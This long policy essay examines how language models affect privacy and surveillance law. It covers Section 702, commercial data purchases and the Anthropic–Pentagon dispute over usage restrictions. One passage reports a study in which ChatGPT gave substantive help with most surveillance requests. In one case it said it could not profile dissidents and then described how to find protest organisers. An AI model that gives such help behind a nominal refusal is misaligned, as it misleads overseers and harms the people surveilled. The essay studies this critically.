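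*Sorrell* doesn't rule out all such laws. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had restricted the records for nearly everyone, with narrow exceptions. In 2021 an Illinois judge also refused to dismiss a privacy lawsuit against Clearview, which had argued that analysing public photos was protected speech. But a ban on inference that applied to everyone would cover a biographer who concludes from a politician's letters that he was depressed. Legislators would need to exempt such work, and each exemption would make the law more like Vermont's.

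Europe handles this conflict with exemptions. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism and academic expression, and it relaxes some rules for research. The exemptions have limits, as a Finnish company found when it published the taxable income of 1.2 million people, which was public at tax offices, and claimed to be doing journalism. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that Finland could stop it, partly because publishing on that scale differed from letting people look up individual records. A reporter who uses a model to identify the official behind an anonymous account has a much stronger claim to an exemption than a website that unmasks everyone who criticised a company.

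Researchers also need some freedom to attempt deanonymization. Lermen and colleagues could not have measured it otherwise, and a strict ban would leave the public relying on companies and intelligence agencies for such measurements.

All of these rules are hard to enforce because people cannot see when someone has inferred something about them. The GDPR gives people a right to see what a company has inferred about them, but they have to know which company to ask. If a recruiter asks a chatbot whether an applicant seems likely to join a union and then rejects her, she sees only the rejection. Trade union membership is sensitive data in the EU and in California, so the law she could rely on is clear enough, but she would have difficulty proving that anyone asked the question.

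## US surveillance law governs collection more than analysis

European data protection law covers both how a company obtains people's writing and what it does with it. Most US surveillance law, by contrast, applies when a government agency obtains the data. Judges and legislators have argued for decades about when the government needs a warrant to get someone's letters, phone records or emails. Far fewer rules cover what the government may do with text it already holds, and the agencies wrote many of those rules themselves.

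The imbalance mattered less when reading was slow. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, gives an example in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid to identify online accounts, 100,000 attempts would cost $100,000 to $400,000. The comparison is loose, since the Army's agents also infiltrated meetings, but an agency would now need far fewer than 1,500 people to read what campaigners write.

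A US agency can get hold of people's data in four main ways.

| Route | What the agency needs | Who outside the agency approves | Rules on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding records from a company | For phone location data, normally a warrant | A judge, for each warrant | Any limits in the warrant |
| Buying data | Money | Nobody | A 2024 framework that each agency applies for itself |
| Section 702 | A foreign target abroad | A court approves the procedures, but not the targets | Court-approved minimization and search rules |
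| Executive Order 12333 | A foreign intelligence purpose, but not always a target | No court | Minimization rules written by the executive branch |

### Demanding records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment did not protect one man's bank cheques or the phone numbers another man had dialled, because both had voluntarily given that information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly to the internet, the Constitution would protect very little of what people store there.

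In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to phone location records. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of such records, so they normally need a warrant. On June 29, 2026, the Court applied the same reasoning to two hours of location data in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for data about every phone within 150 metres. Google supplied anonymised records for 19 users, which the police narrowed to nine and then to three. Google then gave them the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, but left a lower court to decide whether this unusual warrant was valid.

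The reasoning in both cases comes close to practical obscurity. Police once rarely followed a suspect for long because it was difficult and costly, and the Court held that people do not lose their privacy just because tracking has become cheap. A lawyer could make the same argument about reading ten years of somebody's messages. But both cases concerned how the police got the data. In *Chatrie*, the Court repeated an old principle that a search "is good or bad when it starts", whatever it turns up. It had no reason to consider whether an agency that obtained messages lawfully needs new permission to run a better model over them years later.

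The *Chatrie* decision probably protects private writing more than public writing. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, find two conditions for protection in the decision. The data must be highly sensitive, and the person must not have shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Emails should meet both conditions, and the Court compared location records to a user's emails, documents and calendars. A public forum post would probably fail the second condition, because the writer wanted other people to read it. The decision would therefore give little protection to the Hacker News and Reddit posts in the deanonymization experiments.

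### Buying data

Agencies can often buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. They argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government forces a company to hand data over. *Chatrie* did not settle this, because the case did not involve purchased data. Laperruque and Ringrose think the ruling's reasoning undermines the agencies' argument, since people who use a phone app have not agreed to have their data sold or seized. They still don't expect a ruling on purchases soon. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so few people can challenge them, and cases can take years. The warrant in *Chatrie* was seven years old by the time of the ruling.

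The purchases are well documented. The FBI told the Senate that it buys location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). An internal document shows that Customs and Border Protection tracked phones with data from the online advertising industry (Cox, *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, 2026). Patel cites press reports that one military command bought location data, some of it from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the armed forces reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that included browsing histories and, in some cases, the contents of communications.

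The rules on using purchased data are weak. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023) summarises a partly declassified report which found that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, issued a framework that provides for extra care with "sensitive" data. Each agency decides whether a dataset is sensitive, based on whether it holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information or reveals people's "pattern of life" over an extended period. It also chooses which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access or requiring a written justification.

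LLMs make that judgment less reliable. Pseudonymous posts may contain little identifying information when an agency buys them but much more after a model matches the accounts to names. An official's honest initial classification of the data would then be wrong. Patel notes that the framework does not address LLMs' effect on its safeguards.

Disclosure has improved somewhat. In September 2026, ODNI published its first report on how intelligence agencies acquire commercial data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, says the report is short but contains new statistics on purchases of sensitive data, and wants Congress to require similar reports from federal law enforcement.

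### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) provides much of the private writing in intelligence databases. Congress enacted it in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains the legal procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets, minimizing information about Americans and searching the results.
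2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose orders are classified, reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year.
3. The NSA chooses targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad. The court does not review the individual choices.
4. American phone, email and internet companies hand over the targets' communications. If an American has written to a target, the agency gets her message too.
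5. Analysts search the collected messages, and the FBI and other agencies can look for Americans in them without a warrant.

ODNI reported 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government calls its collection of Americans' messages "incidental", but Patel says the NSA has always refused to estimate how many it holds.

The surveillance court found that the FBI had committed "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules for searching these messages, including searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law. They rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, which ODNI called a slight increase.

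Foreigners get much less protection. Section 702 expressly allowed agencies to search the data when vetting foreigners who want to travel to the United States. In the visa programme described earlier, agencies could therefore have checked students' private messages as well as their public posts, although there is no public evidence that they checked the messages.

### Executive Order 12333

The government collects other foreign intelligence under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order permits bulk collection overseas, in which an agency gathers a whole stream of communications without choosing a target. Patel's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, published by Just Security, gives the example of SOMALGET, an NSA programme that recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each one for 30 days. The recordings presumably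 included Americans who called a hotel there.

No court supervises this collection, and the executive branch writes all the rules. Patel thinks it is almost certainly much larger than collection under Section 702. That is plausible because bulk collection needs no targets, but agencies do not publish comparable figures. The FBI has no specific rules on searching this data for information about Americans. Its searches need only have a "valid purpose" and comply with the Constitution and other applicable law.

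### Keeping messages

Minimization rules are the main protection for Americans whose messages an agency has collected under Section 702 or the executive order. Patel argues that LLMs weaken three of these rules, starting with the limit on how long agencies can keep messages. Agencies normally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, but they can keep it longer if a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised foreign intelligence requirement.

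Suppose an agency has 10 million unreviewed messages approaching the retention limit. At one minute each, people would need about 80 working years to read them, so most would expire unread. A model could process them all and draft a justification for keeping each message it flagged as having possible intelligence value. If it flagged 2 per cent, it would produce 200,000 justifications.

A senior official would still have to approve the justifications. At one minute each, this would take more than a year and a half of full-time work, so the official would have to turn most of them down or approve them in batches. Patel fears that the approvals would become a formality. An agency could prevent this by limiting how many justifications an official may sign in a day.

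Patel also expects analysts to keep more material because a future model might find something in it. This seems the more likely problem, since it requires no automation and people keep material whenever they are unsure what will be useful. But an agency could also use the same models to find Americans' irrelevant messages and delete them early.

### Hiding names

When an agency circulates an intelligence report, it usually replaces an American's name with a label such as "USP1", for "US person 1". A reader who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the reader needs to know it and records the decision.

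A model might work out a hidden name without the analyst having to request it from the agency that hid it. Suppose a US person appears in a report only as USP1, a hydrologist at a Midwestern university who discussed a dam survey in Ghana with a foreign target in March. An analyst could ask a model who this is likely to be, and that agency would have no record of the question.

The experiments on interviews with the names removed suggest that this would sometimes work. Nobody has published a similar test on intelligence reports. Those reports may contain fewer personal details than interviews, but an analyst may also be able to compare them with classified databases.

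The formal request also protects people from being misidentified, because the agency that wrote the report knows who USP1 is. A model can only infer the name, and even the strongest set-ups Wen and Li tested gave more wrong names than right ones. An analyst who uses a model instead of making the request may therefore investigate a hydrologist who has never spoken to the target.

### Finding a protest organiser

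The search rules are the easiest to get around. Under Section 702, the restrictions on searching for Americans apply when an analyst enters a term that identifies one, such as a name or an email address. The system records each term, so a reviewer can later ask why the analyst searched for it.

Suppose a woman in Ohio is helping to organise a march against an arms sale. She writes to a campaigner in Europe who is a Section 702 target: "Sound van is booked. Everyone meets at the fountain at noon on Saturday." An analyst who wants to know who is organising the march could search the database in several ways.

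| What the analyst enters | Does it trigger the restrictions on searching for Americans? | Does it find her message? |
|---|---|---|
| Her email address | Yes | Yes |
| The word "protest" | No | No, because she didn't use it |
| "Who is organising Saturday's march?", put to an LLM | No | Probably |

The second row shows that the gap existed before language models. An analyst could always search by topic without triggering the restrictions, but keyword searches missed people who didn't use the expected words. This weakness, rather than the restrictions, protected the woman. Surden would call it a latent structural constraint, and LLMs remove it without any change to the rule.

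An LLM agent might then search for everything else she has written. If it searches by her email address, the agency's software could treat this like a search by a human analyst, record it and wait for approval, but only if the agency built it to do so. Even then, the restrictions would apply only after the model had identified her to the analyst.

She should still be protected by the rule that searches of this data need a proper purpose, normally foreign intelligence, because finding the organiser of a lawful march would not usually qualify. Patel considers this a weak safeguard because the administration has designated more foreign groups as terrorist organisations, which gives officials grounds to investigate Americans with even a remote connection to them. The FBI also repeatedly broke this rule when its agents searched by name. A reviewer who sees a political donor's name in the records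 has an obvious reason to ask questions, but could more easily overlook a general question about a march.

The public statistics could also become misleading. If the FBI counts only searches that use an American's identifier, it would not count the analyst's question, and the number of recorded searches could fall while agents learned more about Americans.

### How much of this is known to happen

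Patel's account combines documented facts with predictions. The FBI's violations and the military's purchases of data are both on record. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would provide AI for its classified networks. Independent researchers have shown that models can re-identify people in redacted text.

There is no public evidence that an agency has used an LLM to justify keeping messages, to uncover a hidden name or to search Section 702 data for a protest organiser. Agencies may use LLMs routinely for all three purposes, or may have banned these uses internally. Patel says Congress has not addressed the use of AI in the Section 702 programme, and any analysis by the surveillance court remains classified.

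The argument about searching is the most convincing because it follows from how the rule works. The rule restricts searches that use typed identifiers, but an LLM can find a person by meaning instead, so the rule will miss some searches for Americans. The argument about retention depends more on how officials behave.

### What the presidential memoranda require

In 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework of safeguards for the agencies. Patel calls it an important step forward but says it gives agencies too much discretion and relies almost entirely on internal oversight. It also did not address how LLMs affect retention, masking and searching.

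President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. His replacement, NSPM-11, is the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It mainly promotes faster adoption of AI, and it includes terms for AI suppliers that grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Its accountability clause contains the ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance mentioned earlier, and forbids the national security agencies from using AI to "censor free speech" or "embed ideological bias". When the agencies use AI, they must respect civil liberties and the laws that protect "the privacy of American citizens".

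The clause makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting these obligations and requires their accountability to keep pace with what AI can do. An agency head who wanted to update the search rules for LLMs could cite that requirement. But the surveillance ban adds little to existing law and does not stop an agency from asking a model a question that the search rules don't restrict. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court, so the woman in Ohio could not sue under it.

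NSPM-11 gave the budget office and a committee on national security systems 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems, including reporting requirements. The policy's publication is unconfirmed. The memorandum does not expressly require the officials to publish it, and an annex due by the same date is classified.

The new policy should match the April 2025 rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Under those rules, DHS classified its tip-sorting model as "not high-impact" because staff make the final decisions. Intelligence analysts also make the final decisions, so the same reasoning could exempt most of their text analysis.

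### The government's case

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that AI needs no further restrictions because the law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. This argument has some merit. The government may not target Americans under Section 702, and the FBI's searches for protesters broke existing rules. A new statute would not by itself make agents more likely to follow the rules.

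However, the claim depends on what counts as mass domestic surveillance. Patel says that the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data, and that the government does not count foreign intelligence programmes because they do not target Americans. Under that definition, an agency could use a model to profile millions of people from purchased data and still truthfully deny conducting mass domestic surveillance.

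The government also argues that restrictions would lead to deaths. In November 2026, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA warned Congress that a delay in restoring Section 702 would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a statement by the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the programme would "increase risk to the Joint Force". In the same release, President Trump stressed the need to stop attackers quickly.

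These are good reasons to keep collecting foreigners' messages, and many critics of the programme want to reform it rather than end it. But the same reasons give weaker support for searching those messages for information about Americans without a warrant. The 60 per cent figure covers everything the programme collects and does not show how much came from such searches. The FBI made about 30 of these searches per working day in 2025, which a court with enough staff could probably review.

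A warrant rule need not delay searches in an emergency, because the Fourth Amendment already allows officers to act without a warrant when the need is urgent enough. A more serious difficulty is that agents at the start of an inquiry often lack probable cause, the evidence a judge needs before issuing a warrant. For example, they may want to search for information about an American because hackers are targeting her, and they could hardly show probable cause against a victim. The rule would need an exception for such cases.

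Speed is a better argument for letting a model read the messages in the first place. A model that can read thousands of foreign-language messages overnight might find a plot that human readers would find too late. Patel accepts that a model's interpretations could help the agencies' foreign intelligence work. But the agency could still use the model this way even if it had to get approval before the analyst saw an American's name.

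### Proposed repairs

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House with bipartisan support in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. *Chatrie* strengthens this approach, because police now need a warrant for even short periods of phone location data. The bill would do much less about text, because a ban that depends on the warrant requirement would not stop an agency from buying ten years of public posts if it doesn't need a warrant to read them.

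The main demand in the dispute over Section 702 is a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York took a step towards this by holding that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment when it searched Section 702 data for information about a US resident without a warrant. The judge treated the search as separate from the collection, a distinction that rules on analysis need. The ruling does not bind other courts.

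Legislators could easily write the warrant requirement in a way that misses LLMs. The Congressional Research Service describes one option as a warrant to search Section 702 data "using U.S. person terms". The current restrictions also depend on the use of those terms, so the analyst's question about Saturday's march would not require a warrant. In a November 12 letter to Congress, more than 25 civil society groups made a broader request for a warrant or other court order before anyone searches Americans' private communications in the Section 702 databases. That wording could cover the analyst's question because the model searches those communications to answer it.

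If the rule is worded broadly and a model looks through the whole database to answer any question, the agency might need a warrant to ask about a Russian submarine. Congress could instead apply the rule to results, so that the model could read everything but the software would withhold an American's name and messages until the analyst had permission to see them. The rule would then apply however the model had found the person. However, the agency would have to recognise which people in the database are American, which is hard to tell from an email address, and the software would make mistakes.

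Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, in 2026 with cosponsors including the Republican Mike Lee. The Brennan Center supports it. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) objects that the bill largely repackages a 2023 version and that Congress rejected such proposals two years earlier. These are fair points about the bill's chances of passing, but they don't address its merits. The same commentator did address the merits of the earlier bill in 2023, arguing that it would damage Section 702.

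Patel wants Congress to go further and address LLMs directly. At a minimum, agencies would have to disclose how their models are trained, how they perform and how they affect Americans. They would also have to show that the limits on retention, masking and searching still work when analysts use the models. The second requirement would be more useful, because an agency could test its own search system with invented messages like the one from Ohio. It could give sensitive results to the surveillance court and the intelligence committees without publishing them.

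None of these proposals would do much to protect foreigners. The warrant requirement the civil society groups want would cover only Americans' communications, so an agency could still search a foreign student's messages without a warrant.

### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. Collection has continued because the law keeps existing court authorisations in force until they run out. According to lawmakers and congressional aides, the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The Brennan Center calculates that it lasts until March 17, 2027. Until then, companies have to comply with the government's directives, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

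*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew the programme before the new Congress takes office. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and says he has never felt so close to winning them. Some supporters hope to attach an extension to the must-pass annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled this by November 18, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on December 4, still describes it as unresolved.

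If Congress does nothing, once the certification expires the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could not realistically do this for 350,000 people. But the agencies would not necessarily have to delete the messages they have already collected, and they could still buy data or collect it under Executive Order 12333.

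The lapse could even leave Americans with less protection. In June, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could let the executive branch write its own search rules, replacing a programme whose rules a court reviews every year.

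## What AI companies forbid, and whether it holds

US law lets an agency run a language model over most of the text it already holds. The company that supplies the model can still refuse, because its usage policy may forbid legal uses. Providers can enforce these policies by training the model to decline certain requests, by finding customers who break the rules and closing their accounts, or by holding customers to their contracts. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on its contract terms with the US military, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company.

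### What the policies say

The policy versions in the table date from December 2024 to October 2025. Companies revise their policies often, so later versions may differ. The last column shows how each policy applies to the consultancy in the earlier example, which infers pseudonymous writers' politics and sells those inferences to a campaign.

| Developer and version | Surveillance | Profiling and inferred traits | Would it stop the consultancy in California? |
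|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No monitoring of people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation | No classifying people by behaviour or personal traits, including inferring sensitive ones; no inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No tracking of a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent | No scoring of people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent; no voter targeting | Probably, as voter targeting |
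| Google, December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | No use of personal data without legally required consent | Unclear |
| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | No espionage | No inferring private or sensitive information, including identity and health, unless the law gives the user the right to | Probably not |
| DeepSeek, R1, January 2025 | No rule | No rule | No |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest. It forbids customers to infer emotions at work from any kind of data, so it covers an employer who scores chat messages for anger, a practice the European Commission's guidelines leave outside the EU's ban. Read literally, it also covers a phone company that marks its customers as friendly or hostile. OpenAI presumably doesn't want to ban customer service, so in practice the clause's scope depends on how OpenAI chooses to enforce it.

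Google's and Meta's clauses depend partly on local law, which makes them easier to apply but less useful, because they inherit the law's gaps. Under Meta's clause, the consultancy would be breaking the rules in Europe but probably not in California. Meta does come closest to naming deanonymization, since its list of things users may not infer includes identity. The other companies address it mainly through general privacy clauses.

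DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use and discrimination based on people's predicted personality. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that permits any use. The change may have mattered little, because DeepSeek could not see who broke the old licence, just as Meta cannot see who breaks its much stricter terms for Llama.

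Companies can also loosen their rules at any time. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024. That November, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its military ban. In February 2025, Google dropped a public promise not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms.

### When the model refuses

Refusal, which companies train into the model, is the only one of the three methods that can work before any harm occurs. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan on how the company trains Claude to follow broad principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained on principles can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but nobody can predict all its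 answers.

In their October 2026 study of ChatGPT, Hussain and Nicholas Vincent tested how often it refuses to help with surveillance. Between March and May, they typed 55 plainly worded requests into the free public website, each in a new session without logging in, and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the requests. It helped with six of the seven about physical systems such as camera networks, but only two of the seven about automated systems that act on people with little human review.

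Some of the requests involved the kind of inference OpenAI's policy forbids. When asked to specify a product that would secretly profile employees, ChatGPT described how to estimate who was likely to resign, who agreed with management and who might file a complaint, and added a disclaimer about legal compliance. When asked for a way to sort people by political ideology, it explained which features of their language to use but declined to write the program.

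In one case, ChatGPT said it could not help identify or profile dissidents, then described how a government could combine social media, phone records and camera footage to find the organisers of a protest. Anyone who judges a model by whether it says "I can't help with that" would count this as a successful refusal.

The count of 33 doesn't seem to depend on harsh scoring. A standard automated classifier put compliance with the plain requests at 57 per cent, compared with the researchers' figure of 60. Two other AI models scored all the answers in the study, and their scores matched the human ones between 84 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its instructions.

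The researchers warn that the percentages describe only their own set of requests, so they cannot be used to estimate how often ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's rules. They chose the requests by hand and adjusted them after trying early versions on ChatGPT. They tested one product, once per request, and the website did not show which version of the model was answering. Some requests were also close to ordinary engineering. For example, detecting tiredness in lorry drivers is surveillance, but a haulage firm may have a good reason to do it.

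The study also tested only ChatGPT's advice about surveillance. It did not ask ChatGPT to infer from a stranger's posts how she votes. The experiments on identifying writers come closer to that, and they suggest that refusals are not much of an obstacle. Claude Fable 5.2 named most of the anonymous peer reviewers, which it could not have done if it had usually refused.

Stricter training would stop more misuse but also more legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to let the agency use the model for its work. A public health agency can explain its needs to the supplier, but a small charity that studies extremist forums may just be refused.

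### When the provider closes the account

A provider that hosts its model can look for misuse and ban the people responsible. In its best-known surveillance case, OpenAI banned the accounts that used ChatGPT to debug the protest-monitoring tool described earlier, an operation it called "Peer Review", in February 2025. Hussain and Vincent add that the operators had ChatGPT analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. The operators' promotional material described sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad.

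The ban took away the operators' coding assistant but probably did not stop their tool. OpenAI's investigators believed that the tool ran on a version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model. If they were right, OpenAI could see the misuse but could not stop the tool, because Meta's model did the reading, and Meta could not see the misuse.

OpenAI's October 2025 threat report described more bans of this kind. One user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, wanted help planning a system to track the travel of Uyghurs considered high-risk. Another asked for promotional material for a tool that would search Western social networks for political and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had deployed either system.

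These reports show that detection sometimes works, but not how often. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders don't know how many similar accounts it missed. The users in both reports made detection easier by describing what they were building and for whom. A data broker who only asked for summaries of a few thousand posts would look like any other customer.

AI companies are least able to detect forbidden uses by the customers with the most text. Anthropic's models for national security agencies, called Claude Gov, include software that gives each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court called the usage policy for military customers "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic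 has no technical means of enforcing, so Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it.

### How the Pentagon dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for this customer, and by January 2026 its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still banned two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans". At first the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem, and it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

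In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research and technology.

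US forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made matters worse. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a contractor that used Claude, about the model's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the appeals court's opinion, quotes Michael's conclusion that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei said in February that the company had never objected to particular operations.

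Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

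Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. Hegseth signed a formal designation on March 3. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had based the designation on two different laws. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

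The Pentagon found other suppliers without waiting for the courts. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Just Security reports that most of these companies accepted the Pentagon's view that the law already bans mass surveillance of Americans. Some, including OpenAI, said their agreements also ban it.

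### Two courts, two answers

The rulings came a month apart and reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | "Any person" |
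| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims; the judge blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found the government's evidence thin. Its entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but backed away from this in court. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason was that it did not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

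The government's own conduct also counted against it. Right after the designation, the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and said the two sides were "very close". By August it was discussing work on Claude Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic's speech, and the Fifth Amendment by not giving the company a hearing beforehand. The court also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

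The D.C. Circuit judges interpreted the 2018 law, which is broader and covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates its product in this way when it trains Claude to decline tasks. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a back door didn't help Anthropic's case, because the department would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train each one.

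The majority also found that the company's speech had not caused the designation. It argued that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, that the department gave it a large contract anyway, and that Hegseth acted only when the negotiations collapsed (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The point about timing is fair, but Hegseth's post that day attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as well as its refusal.

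Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the free speech question. She thought "manipulate" should mean something similarly hostile and deceptive to the terms listed with it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

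Her reading seems the better one for AI. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and retrains them for each new version, so under the majority's definition all eight new suppliers could be supply chain risks. They differ from Anthropic in having accepted the contract. A security law that depends on that difference gives the Secretary a powerful negotiating tool. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority, for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

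The two rulings can both stand. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

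### What NSPM-11 demands of vendors

While the courts were considering the case, the president made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026. The memorandum says earlier administrations created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Two of its clauses affect what an AI company can refuse.

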